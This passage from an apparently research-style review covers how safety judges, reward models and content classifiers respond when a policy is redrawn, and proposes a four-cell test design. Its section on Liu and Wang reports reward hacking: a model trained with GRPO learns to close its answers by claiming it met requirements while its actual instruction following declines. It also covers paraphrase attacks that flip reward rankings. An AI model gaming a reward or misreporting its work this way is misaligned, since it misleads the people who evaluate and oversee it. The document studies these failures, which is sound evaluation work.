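Stronger judges have responded more clearly in a related test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests safety judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, under a strict content policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Random errors would not almost all go in the same direction, so the judges must have been responding to the policies, although, as with CoPE's strictness variants, they may have followed the tone instead of the rules. It is also unknown how many verdicts should have changed, because some items are safe under both policies or unsafe under both.

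### Missed flips and unwanted flips

Reversing a criterion changes its wording as well as its meaning, and either could affect the verdict. A test therefore also needs changes that should make no difference, like the reordered rules in Li and colleagues' test of guardrails. Chen and colleagues measure two rates:

S = P(verdict stays the same | the correct verdict stays the same)
R = P(verdict changes | the correct verdict changes).

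A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

The researchers edited scientific claims but kept the criterion fixed: whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, style or word order. Others made the claim too strong, as three annotators confirmed. Seven judges from several companies graded the claims on a scale. The researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that S, the share of irrelevant edits that left the verdict unchanged, was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R, the share of relevant edits that changed the verdict, was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the relevant edits.

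The judges were worse at noticing some kinds of exaggeration than others. If a study finds that a method may improve forecasts for one river basin, a writer can exaggerate by claiming that it works in other settings or by deleting "may". The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to sound more certain than its evidence allows, because doing so would carry little risk of a lower score.

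Ordinary reward models also reverse their rankings when they shouldn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started with pairs that four reward models had ranked correctly. The researchers found the words that most influenced the scores and had GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, repeating this up to 15 times or until the ranking reversed. On a dataset of harmless and harmful responses, this reversed 30.7% to 53.2% of the correct rankings, depending on the model. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 26.6% to 76.0%.

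The researchers searched for rewordings that would cause a flip, so these rates don't measure how often an average rewording would cause one. The model with the highest rates in both tests had ranked only 53.0% of the original pairs correctly, so many of its correct rankings may have been lucky. The rewrites also may not always preserve everything that matters. In one example, a measured reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes a breezy one that opens with "Wow", which a rater could reasonably like less even if the advice is the same.

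| Study | What changed | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts or rankings that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagaria and colleagues | Criterion reversed, Gemma's responses | Yes, in most cases | 16.8% |
| Bagaria and colleagues | Criterion reversed, Llama's responses | Yes, in most cases | 32.2% |
| *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* | Strict policy replaced by a lenient one | For some items | 32% to 71% |
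| *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* | Exceptions moved to another place in the policy | No | 6% to 9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claim made too strong | Yes | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Format, style or word order | No | 5.5% |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Paraphrase chosen to cause a flip | No | 30.7% to 53.2% |

The safety judges and the judges of scientific claims both reacted much more to relevant changes than to irrelevant ones. The experiment with reversed criteria did not test irrelevant changes. If Bagaria and colleagues had also reworded each criterion without changing its meaning, the difference between the flip rates for reversed and reworded criteria would show how much the reversal itself mattered.

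The order of the responses can also cause unwanted changes in ranking. Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything ranked 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs correctly when the better response came first, but only 65.1% when it came second. Their own model avoids this by scoring each response separately.

### When preferences drift without a stated criterion

Users often change what they want without telling anyone, so a reward model may not be given the new criterion. It then has to learn from new ratings, as classifiers do in a data stream. A simple approach is to give older comparisons less weight, so that a comparison made at time t has weight γ^(T − t) at the current time T. If γ is 0.99 per day, a comparison from 100 days ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one.

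This also discounts preferences that have not changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but still cares about accuracy. The system uses a small reward model to choose among responses from different language models. It tracks its uncertainty about different features of users and responses. When its prediction error for a user exceeds that user's recent average, it increases its uncertainty about the features involved and explores alternatives. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, so predicting a rating of 0.85 when the user gives 0.40 adds about 20 times as much uncertainty as an error of 0.1 would.

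The researchers tested PEARL on ratings from 1,500 people and simulated a change in some of their preferences. PEARL did 4.0 points better than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. After preferences reversed, models that received no updates scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for choosing at random. The experiment measured recovery from simulated changes, and PEARL needs at least one surprising rating before it can respond to a change.

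### Do better scores lead to better-trained models?

A reward model that ranks well on a benchmark is useful only if training on its scores produces good behavior. Liu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* with ReVeR, a two-part reward model. The first part writes a rubric for each instruction, and the second scores each response against that rubric, running short programs to check requirements such as word limits.

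They measured three things: how often the reward model picks the better of two responses (preference accuracy), how closely its criteria match those that experts wrote for the same instructions (rubric fidelity), and how well a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, performs after training on the reward model's scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of better and worse responses that the reward model picked. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the reward model keeps scoring new responses throughout training.

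| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Rubric fidelity (F1, instruction-following tasks) | Trained model's average, DPO | Trained model's average, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9% | 32.2% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3% | 34.9% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, first version | 68.1% | 46.3% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 38.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM-8B was more accurate than Rubric-RM-8B, yet GRPO training with Rubric-ARM-8B's scores left Qwen2.5-7B below its starting average of 53.9. On a strict test of instruction following, the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general response quality, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

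Training made the model more likely to end a response by summarizing or assessing its own work. It did so in 133 of 541 responses in the instruction-following test, up from 10 before training, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to have met the requirements, up from 1. DPO with the same reward model caused no such decline, perhaps because it gave the model less opportunity to find what raised its score.

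A reward model can also have the right criterion and apply it badly. One instruction required the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM-8B both included this rule in their rubrics. One response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the response with 16 every time, while Rubric-ARM-8B, which only read the text, chose the one with 13 every time.

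Reinforcement learning made ReVeR slightly more accurate but moved its criteria further from those of the experts. Liu and Wang rewarded the part of ReVeR that writes rubrics when the resulting scores ranked the better of two responses first. If both responses are in Spanish, the rule "write entirely in Spanish" does not help rank them, so including it earns no reward. The rubrics lost many explicit requirements like this one and gained general qualities such as accuracy. Losing such a requirement can be harmless when the reward model compares two existing responses, but a model in training might start writing in English, and a rubric without the Spanish requirement would not penalize that.

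The evidence for treating the three measures separately comes mainly from Rubric-ARM-8B. Models trained with the two versions of ReVeR differed by less than a point, and all the results come from training a single language model. Across the four reward models, higher accuracy still tended to go with better DPO results.

PrincipleBench scores also failed to predict the result of training in one comparison. Wang and colleagues built a second version of their reward model that reasons before scoring. It judged 83.8% of PrincipleBench pairs correctly, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But when they used each model to train Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-32B's score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the reasoning model and to 47.5 with the ordinary one. The two reward models differ in more than whether they read a criterion, so the gain may have come from the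 reasoning. The reasoning model had scored higher on RM-Bench, so a developer relying on that benchmark instead of PrincipleBench would have chosen the more useful model.

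## Who sets the boundary, and should a model follow every change?

Flip pairs and reward benchmarks compare a model's verdicts with labels that someone has decided are correct. If a label is wrong, a model that applies the definition perfectly loses points. Reviewers of PolicyShiftBench accepted 95% of the labels they checked, so a faultless model would probably fail some of the benchmark's flip pairs.

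Some wrong labels are accidental mistakes, but others arise because labelers move the category boundary, even when they are trying to keep it fixed.

### People widen a category as its members become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the second group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% for the last 200. By the end, students in the second group were calling some dots blue that they had called not blue at the start. The first group's answers hardly changed.

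The researchers found the same widening with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

| Question | Participants | Items each person judged | Share from the target category at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% | 6% |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% | 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 | 33% | 4% |

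The faces came from a computer-generated series that ran from not very threatening to very threatening. The proposals included borderline cases, such as giving participants a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

As blue dots became less common, students called more of the in-between dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the change, when they asked students to answer consistently, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

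In these experiments, changing the mix of items, P(X), changed the labels people gave to the same items, P(Y|X). The same could happen on a platform whose rule has not changed. Suppose moderators label 20 of 100 borderline messages as threats. A year later, explicit threats have become rare, and the moderators label 35 of the same 100 as threats, including the original 20. A classifier that still reproduces the first set of labels now differs from the moderators' new labels on 15 messages, so the platform would record a drop in accuracy even though the classifier has not changed.

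The earlier labels are not necessarily right either. Levari and colleagues point out that a question such as "Is this face threatening?" has no objectively correct answer, so they could measure a change in judgment but not count errors.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. A platform therefore can't assume that its moderators become stricter as violations decline, and would have to check by having them re-judge some old messages.

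### Do language models do the same?

Nobody appears to have repeated the dot, face and proposal experiments with a large language model. The effect could appear in a language model that judges many items in one conversation, but not in a classifier with fixed parameters that judges each item separately, because the classifier's answer doesn't depend on earlier items.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested a tiny neural network that reads short sequences of numbers. They trained it to separate high numbers from low ones, first with an even mix and then with 90% of the numbers from the lower half. When tested on the uneven mix, the network identified almost all of the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. They conclude that it favored the common category, the opposite of what people did.

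Alternatively, the network's boundary may not have moved at all. The labeling formula gives numbers near the midpoint some probability of either label. If the researchers drew labels at random from this formula, about 40% of the rare labels would belong to numbers just below the midpoint, and a boundary fixed at the midpoint would correctly classify only 60% of the rare category. This fits the size of that category, which had 161 of the 999 test items. Labels that switched exactly at the midpoint would have put only about 100 there.

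Larger models' judgments do depend on the other items they are shown. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model rated the relevance of documents in batches, and tended to score later documents lower when earlier ones were highly relevant. This resembles the human effect, since a mediocre document scored higher when good ones were scarce. But *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that three small models caught a larger share of harmful sentences when they made up more of the text, which is closer to the pattern in visual search.

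In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on content moderation, code review and judgments about healthy meals. Each model judged items alone and then after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The model's most common verdict with the history differed from its verdict without it in 15.3% of comparisons overall and 10.9% in content moderation. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the models sometimes changed their answers even without a history. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item. This matters for flip pairs too, since a model that judges both sides in one conversation might change its verdict because of the earlier answer rather than the new rule.

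### Graders who revise their criteria

People also change their standards for good reasons. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for judging a language model's outputs. The study found that users need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria, which it calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have written them in advance.

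For example, a grader who at first grades only for accuracy might notice after 50 responses that many restate the question, and begin to mark these down. A reward model trained on all the grades would receive contradictory labels for the same fault. If the tester tested the model on the last 50 grades, its errors might only show that it had learned the grader's first standard.

Unlike the students who began to see purple dots as blue, this grader may well endorse the change. If so, the earlier grades are out of date, and the grader can correct them by regrading with the new criterion. But if a moderator's judgment has shifted because the mix of items changed, the newer labels may be the ones that need correcting. Someone has to ask the people who gave the labels which has happened, because the labels alone are not enough to tell.

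### Labels that apply a rule and labels that record opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive labeling, dataset designers write a rule and ask annotators to apply it, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labeling, the designers ask annotators for their own opinions. Disagreement between annotators is a sign of a mistake or an unclear rule under the prescriptive approach, but may just reflect differences of opinion under the descriptive one.

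Suppose ten people read an insult to a senator and six find it unacceptable. The platform then permits insults to public figures. If the original label was based on the old rule, it changes from "block" to "allow", and anyone with the new rule can work this out. If the label recorded the readers' opinions, it stays at six out of ten, because a new rule does not change what those people think of the message. The platform would have to ask again to learn whether opinion has changed.

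Only prescriptive labels, therefore, clearly show whether a model should follow a redrawn boundary. A model that keeps its old verdict under the new rule is wrong by prescriptive labels but may match descriptive ones exactly. Testers can run into this problem when they reuse public datasets. Caltech researchers describing tests on five toxicity datasets explain that each dataset defined toxic, hateful or offensive content in its own way. They warn that a model's understanding of such a term may lean towards the majority's interpretation instead of the one the task requires.

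A prescriptive label is only as clear as the rule it applies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model which must give a verdict under a vague rule has to pick one interpretation, so the people who wrote the rule leave the hard cases to the model. The verdict can still look as if it followed from the rule. If a policy does not specify whether a shop owner in a viral video is a public figure, a tester who marks "block" as wrong is scoring the model against a decision that is not in the policy. The fair response is to settle the question in the policy or leave the item out of the test.

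### Meta's 2025 rules on hateful conduct

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote the rules on hate speech for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Meta changed the section's title from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". It removed a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of the offline violence that could result.

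Meta also added text allowing "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate and the casual use of words like "weird". *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups* (Sharma, 2025) reports, based on Meta's log of changes, that users may now also call transgender people "it" and refer to women as property. Slurs remained banned (Fortune, 2025), as did stereotypes that Meta links to intimidation, such as blackface and Holocaust denial.

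These edits affect labels in different ways. A post that calls gay people mentally ill goes from forbidden to permitted, so it forms a flip pair under the old and new texts. A post with a slur is forbidden under both and should keep its label. The deleted statement about intimidation explained the rule but didn't forbid anything, so removing it changes no label directly. The deletion could still affect a model that reads the policy, if the model used that explanation to decide hard cases.

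The new permission is also narrow, covering allegations based on gender or sexual orientation but not, for example, religion. A classifier retrained on new labels might learn to allow every accusation of mental illness, because that rule fits the newly permitted posts just as well. A test using only posts about gay and transgender people would not reveal this mistake.

### OpenAI's 2026 revision of its Model Spec

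OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of October 29, 2026 changed it less sharply than Meta changed its rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now built around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care.

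Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the changes in more detail:

- A new section on faithfulness to human intent includes an updated chain of command, which determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them.
- A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.
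- New defaults cover support for human agency and respect for relevant social norms.
- OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the rulebook now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

Retiring a rule is different from reversing it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, from February 2025, with a section of default guidance on formatting and delivery. Suppose one such default favored plain paragraphs over bulleted lists, so a reward model that applied it would rank paragraphs above the same content in bullets. If OpenAI then retired the default, the Model Spec would favor neither format. The pair would no longer have a correct ranking, so a reward model that kept its old ranking would not have failed a flip pair.

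The new subsection on context also means that a tester who records only the latest request may leave out part of the input. If a user's earlier conversations affect which response is better, two identical requests could have different correct answers under the same version of the document.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons, so they do little to show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Such examples would also make poor test items, because a model could get them right under either version. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. A model's failure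 to follow the new text may therefore mean only that its training has not caught up.

### Most changes in P(Y|X) are not new definitions

Deliberate redraws like these are easy to identify because someone publishes a new text. Most evidence on how often P(Y|X) changes comes from tabular data, where each row describes a person or case and each column records a fact such as age or occupation. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Jiashuo Liu and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind.

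A follow-up study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. The researchers trained models on data from one US state and tested them on another, for 7,650 combinations of task and states. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned at least $50,000 a year. That threshold is the same in every state, so it can't have caused any change in P(Y|X). But two nurses of the same age and education in different states may have different chances of earning that much because local wages differ. Zeng and colleagues attribute such changes to missing variables.

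*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) adds that a missing variable can affect both the inputs and the label, so a change in its distribution can shift P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) at once. The paper also shows that inputs carrying information about the missing variable can improve predictions in a new setting.

Food stamp eligibility comes closer to a redrawn boundary, because rules differ by state and the same household might qualify in one state and not in another. But the label records whether a household received food stamps, which also depends on whether it applied. In Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a strong model lost only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on this task when tested on a different region.

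TableShift also shows why a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to one type of shift. Across its 15 tasks, a model's original accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. This is consistent with the finding that P(Y|X) often changes, because label frequencies and P(Y|X) can change together. Gardner and colleagues say that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X).

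The tabular results therefore support the claim that concept drift is common, but they provide little evidence about how often people redefine categories. They are also hard to apply to content moderation, where a company can change a fifth of its labels with one revision, as on RedNotes. If a platform's labels drift, it should first look for a missing fact or a change in how moderators judge, unless it knows that somebody rewrote the rule.

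### Should a model follow any clear rule?

Even when a new rule is clear, people disagree about whether a classifier should always apply it. One position, which SingGuard's design follows, is that the classifier should always apply the operator's rules. The platform answers to its users and to the law for its policy, and it can't predict or explain the decisions of a classifier that overrides that policy. If a supplier had given Meta a classifier with a permanent ban on calling gay people mentally ill, Meta could not have used it to apply its new rules. Many people would welcome that result, but a supplier that users may never have heard of would have made the decision instead of Meta.

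The opposing view is that some limits should hold whatever definition a model receives. OpenAI takes this approach with its own models. According to Newsroom America, the company sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. A fixed limit protects against an operator who wants to cause harm, a mistake in a policy, and a definition that a user has planted in the text. It also puts someone else's judgment above the operator's. Limits can come from the law as well as from the supplier. Sharma, for example, argues that Meta's new rules probably breach its duties under the UK's Online Safety Act.

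A classifier with a fixed limit computes

f(x, d) = block, if x is in L; otherwise, the verdict under d,

where L is the set of items it must block under any definition d. The choice of L changes which answer counts as correct. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one policy that forbids an item and one that permits it. In 80 pairs the item is an insult to a politician, and in 20 it is a death threat. One tester scores by the supplied policy alone, while another requires the classifier to block death threats under both policies.

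| Classifier | Pairs passed, supplied policy alone | Pairs passed, fixed limit on death threats |
|---|---|---|
| Applies every policy | 100% | 80% |
| Applies every policy to insults but always blocks death threats | 80% | 100% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 20% |

If a model doesn't flip on a death threat, the first tester counts that as an error and the second counts it as a success. Both would count it as an error if the model didn't flip on an insult, so they disagree about only a fifth of the pairs.

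The last row shows a weakness in scoring with fixed limits. A classifier that never uses the policy still passes 20 pairs because it always blocks death threats, just as a classifier with a deliberate limit would. Only its results on insults show that it isn't using the policy. A supplier who wants credit for a refusal should therefore state the limit before the test. Otherwise, the supplier could claim that any failure to follow a policy was deliberate.

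The case for following any clear rule is stronger for a classifier that only labels content, because a supplier can put fixed limits in a separate check. If an operator's policy allowed death threats, the classifier would label one as allowed, but the separate check would block it. Testers could then score each part against its own standard. Separate scoring is harder with a chatbot, because the same model interprets the instructions and acts on them.

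Current evidence gives little reason to treat most verdicts that stay the same after a policy change as deliberate limits. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, judges changed their verdicts less often on clear items than on ambiguous ones when a strict policy became lenient. Gemini Flash, for example, changed 30% of its verdicts on clear items and 50% on ambiguous ones. A fixed limit on serious harm could produce this pattern, but so could a correct reading of a lenient policy that still forbids serious harm.

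*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested kept the same verdict on a large majority of items after receiving new context. They were more likely to change their verdicts on items whose words are rare in a large collection of web text, which the study uses as a rough measure of how little a model already knows about an item. If designers had deliberately limited when judges change their verdicts, that limit should depend on how serious the harm is rather than how common the words are.

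## A test that separates the explanations

When a judge keeps its verdict after a policy change, it may be ignoring the policy, or it may have failed to recognize what the policy describes. Tests that change only the rule or only the kinds of item cannot separate these explanations, but a test that changes each alone and then both together could. Nobody appears to have run the full test, so the design here is a proposal assembled from published methods.

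### Four cells

Suppose a platform has a classifier that reads a rule together with each message. The old rule against harassment is

block if threat OR slur OR insult.

The platform then permits insults to public figures, so the new rule is

block if threat OR slur OR (insult AND NOT aimed at a public figure).

The tester trains the classifier on several rules, none of which exempts public figures, and keeps the new rule out of training. The tester also holds out some kinds of message. In training, threats announce violence outright, insults are plain name-calling, and slurs come from a fixed list. The held-out threats describe the recipient's home, the held-out insults are mock praise such as "Well done, you finally read a book", and the held-out slurs are not on the list.

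| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | Has the classifier learned its task? | Does it apply a rule it was not trained on? |
| New kinds | Does it extend the category to unfamiliar members, as BREEDS asks? | Can it do both at once? |

The same messages appear under both rules, so only the rule differs between the columns. PolicyShiftBench does not allow this comparison. Song and colleagues tested familiar and held-out policies on two sets that share only 17 of the 265 images, so a gap between the two scores could come from the images.

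For a pretrained model, "new" means absent from the data used to train it for this task. To use kinds that were also absent from pretraining, a tester would have to invent them after pretraining ended. A classifier that cannot take a rule as input belongs only in the left column, because the tester already knows what errors it will make under the new rule.

### Recording facts instead of verdicts

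Annotators record facts about each message, and a program applies the rule to those facts to get the label, as in PolicyShiftBench. For harassment, they record whether a message contains a threat, slur or insult, and who its target is.

Annotators should record the offices a message's target holds and the target's number of followers, not just "public figure: yes". If a later rule moves the threshold from 10,000 followers to 100,000, a program can then relabel every message. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* makes the same point about customer management, where class definitions often split numbers at fairly arbitrary thresholds. A company can apply a new definition to old records only if it kept the underlying numbers.

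The test writer can settle the label of a veiled threat such as "the blue door, the broken gate" by adding that the recipient's house has a blue door and that the sender has no reason to go there. The classifier needs this background too, or it could only guess.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) shows a way to check such annotations. Its test of hate speech classifiers has 18 groups of short hateful messages and 11 groups of harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five people labeled each message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the message and all others made from the same template.

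Because HateCheck counts abuse as hateful only if it targets a protected group, "I will hurt you" is not hateful in that test. A rule against harassment would forbid it, so the same message under the two rules is a ready-made flip pair.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, tagged HateCheck's messages with facts such as the group targeted and whether it is historically dominant, so that they could adjust the labels to fit the definitions behind six hate speech datasets. When a definition did not mention an aspect, such as stereotypes, they set no expectation for it. A tester should likewise leave out messages where the rule is unclear. Models trained on the six datasets did much worse on the tagged messages than on their own test data. But each model was trained on only one dataset and never received a definition as input, so the study does not show whether any of them could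 apply a second definition.

### Messages in sets of five

A classifier can be right by luck. If it does not recognize mock praise as an insult, it will allow mock praise of a senator, which is correct under the new rule. The tester writes messages in sets of five to expose these lucky answers.

| Message | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against a senator | Block | Block |
| Slur aimed at a senator | Block | Block |
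| Insult to a neighbor | Block | Block |
| The same insult to the senator | Block | Allow |
| Polite criticism of the senator | Allow | Allow |

The classifier passes a set under a rule only if all five verdicts are right. If it can't recognize insults, it will wrongly allow the insult to the neighbor. If it allows anything that mentions a politician, it will wrongly allow the threat. Blocking everything or allowing everything fails under both rules, and deciding each verdict by coin toss passes one set in 32, or 3%. A classifier that is right 97% of the time on each message, with independent errors, passes only 86% of sets, so the tester should also report accuracy for each type of message.

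This way of scoring comes from contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to existing test items, usually ones that changed the correct answer. One model, which had to decide whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs, was 76.4% accurate on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but it got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. Contrast sets vary the item under a fixed rule. Judging sets of five items under two rules also varies the rule for each item, as flip pairs do.

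For most of the ten datasets, an expert took one to three minutes per edit. The harassment test needs 4,000 messages to make 400 sets of familiar kinds and 400 of new kinds. At that rate, writing them would take about 67 to 200 hours.

### Regrouping the BREEDS categories

Once the facts are on record, a new rule is just a new way of grouping the same items. This turns the BREEDS recipe into a test of a redrawn boundary:

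1. Sort the items into narrow kinds that no rule will change, such as "mock praise of a public figure".
2. Group the kinds into "block" and "allow" under the old rule.
3. Put some kinds in the training set and others in the test set.
4. Regroup the same kinds under the new rule, without touching any item.

BREEDS consists of the first three steps. In the third step, the tester should split threats, slurs and the two types of insult separately, because a purely random split might put every insult to a public figure in the test set. An item whose recorded kind is u has the old label g_old(u) and the new label g_new(u), and the boundary has moved for exactly those items where g_old(u) ≠ g_new(u).

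Santurkar and colleagues point out that when a dataset has no hierarchy, the effort of grouping it by hand depends on the number of classes, not the number of items. If 4,000 messages fall into 20 kinds, a person can apply a new rule to all of them with 20 decisions. Similarly, one decision places every polar bear image with brown bears if the rule groups animals by family, or with Arctic foxes if it groups them by habitat.

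*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this construction. In its benchmark, EvoShift-Bench, each image has a fixed annotation, which an old rule and a revised rule map to labels. Some revisions split or merge classes. Others keep the same classes but change which features of a bird, such as wing color or bill shape, decide its class. The harassment rule is similar in that it keeps the labels "block" and "allow" and moves one kind of message between them. Some tests also change the images' appearance, such as from photographs to sketches, but the benchmark does not cross new kinds of member with new rules.

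The design of EvoShift-Bench is more useful than its scores. EvoShift-Bench reports that a model with no update was right on 51.6% of the items whose label had changed. A model that had learned the old rule well should get nearly all of those wrong.

Lamaakal (2026) applied the same idea to financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*. Because the two studies share a lead author, the second is not independent support for the method, but it usefully distinguishes the size of an edit from the number of labels it changes. Lowering a threshold for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000 affects only payments between those amounts. A tester should therefore count the changed labels before choosing a rule, since a long rewrite might leave too few flip pairs to measure.

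Regrouping also happens outside benchmarks. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) describes Mapillary, a collection of street scenes whose curators relabeled the same images with a new list of classes. They split "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway". Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend a fixed labeling budget on new images, because that produces more labeled data for training. A tester needs old images relabeled instead, because a flip pair requires both the old and new labels for one item.

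Other benchmarks each contain one part of the design. *CLEO* (2024) splits broad classes such as "vehicle" step by step and evaluates split and unsplit classes separately. *When Classes Evolve* (2026) keeps each class's label but changes its members, using pictures from before and after a marked change in form.

### How the four cells tell models apart

The scores below are invented. They show the share of sets that four imaginary classifiers might pass.

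| Classifier (invented scores) | Familiar kinds, old rule | New kinds, old rule | Familiar kinds, new rule | New kinds, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed category | 90% | 84% | 2% | 2% |
| Follows surface cues | 88% | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Obeys the text but misses new kinds | 89% | 14% | 83% | 11% |
| Obeys the text and recognizes new kinds | 91% | 83% | 85% | 76% |

All four classifiers perform alike on familiar kinds of message under the old rule, the only combination an ordinary accuracy test covers. The classifier with a fixed category has learned the platform's old definition of harassment. It correctly classifies mock praise as an insult, but still blocks insults to senators. The one that follows surface cues has learned the wording of its training messages. The third applies the exemption to plain name-calling, but misses mock praise under either rule.

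If the test used only BREEDS, the classifier with a fixed category would tie with the best one. The classifier that misses new kinds would also tie with the best one if the test used only flip pairs made from familiar kinds. A platform choosing between these two classifiers would need to estimate whether new forms of abuse or changes of policy will be more common.

Three of the cells are enough to tell these four classifiers apart. The remaining one, new kinds under the new rule, checks whether the two abilities work together. If they combine without interfering, the last classifier should pass about

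83% × (85/91) ≈ 78%

of the sets in that cell, close to its 76%. A score of 40% would point to a separate problem. For instance, a classifier might sense that mock praise is abusive without identifying it as an insult, and so never connect it with an exemption for insults.

If a classifier can answer questions, the tester should also ask it about the facts of the message, such as "Does this message insult its target?" A classifier that answers correctly but gives the wrong verdict has recognized the facts and misapplied the rule.

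### Controls

Each set of five already contains four messages whose labels should not change. Lamaakal and colleagues score such items separately from the changed ones, then combine the two accuracies as 2CU/(C + U), where C is accuracy on changed items and U is accuracy on unchanged items. The untouched classifier that kept 80% accuracy after the platform permitted insults to public figures would score zero on this measure, because it gets every changed message wrong.

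Further controls change the rule's text.

| Change to the new rule | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing its meaning | Same verdicts | The classifier depends on particular words |
| Move the exemption to another place | Same verdicts | It depends on position |
| Replace "insult" and "threat" with "Category 1" and "Category 2", and define both | Same verdicts | It relies on the names and not the definitions |
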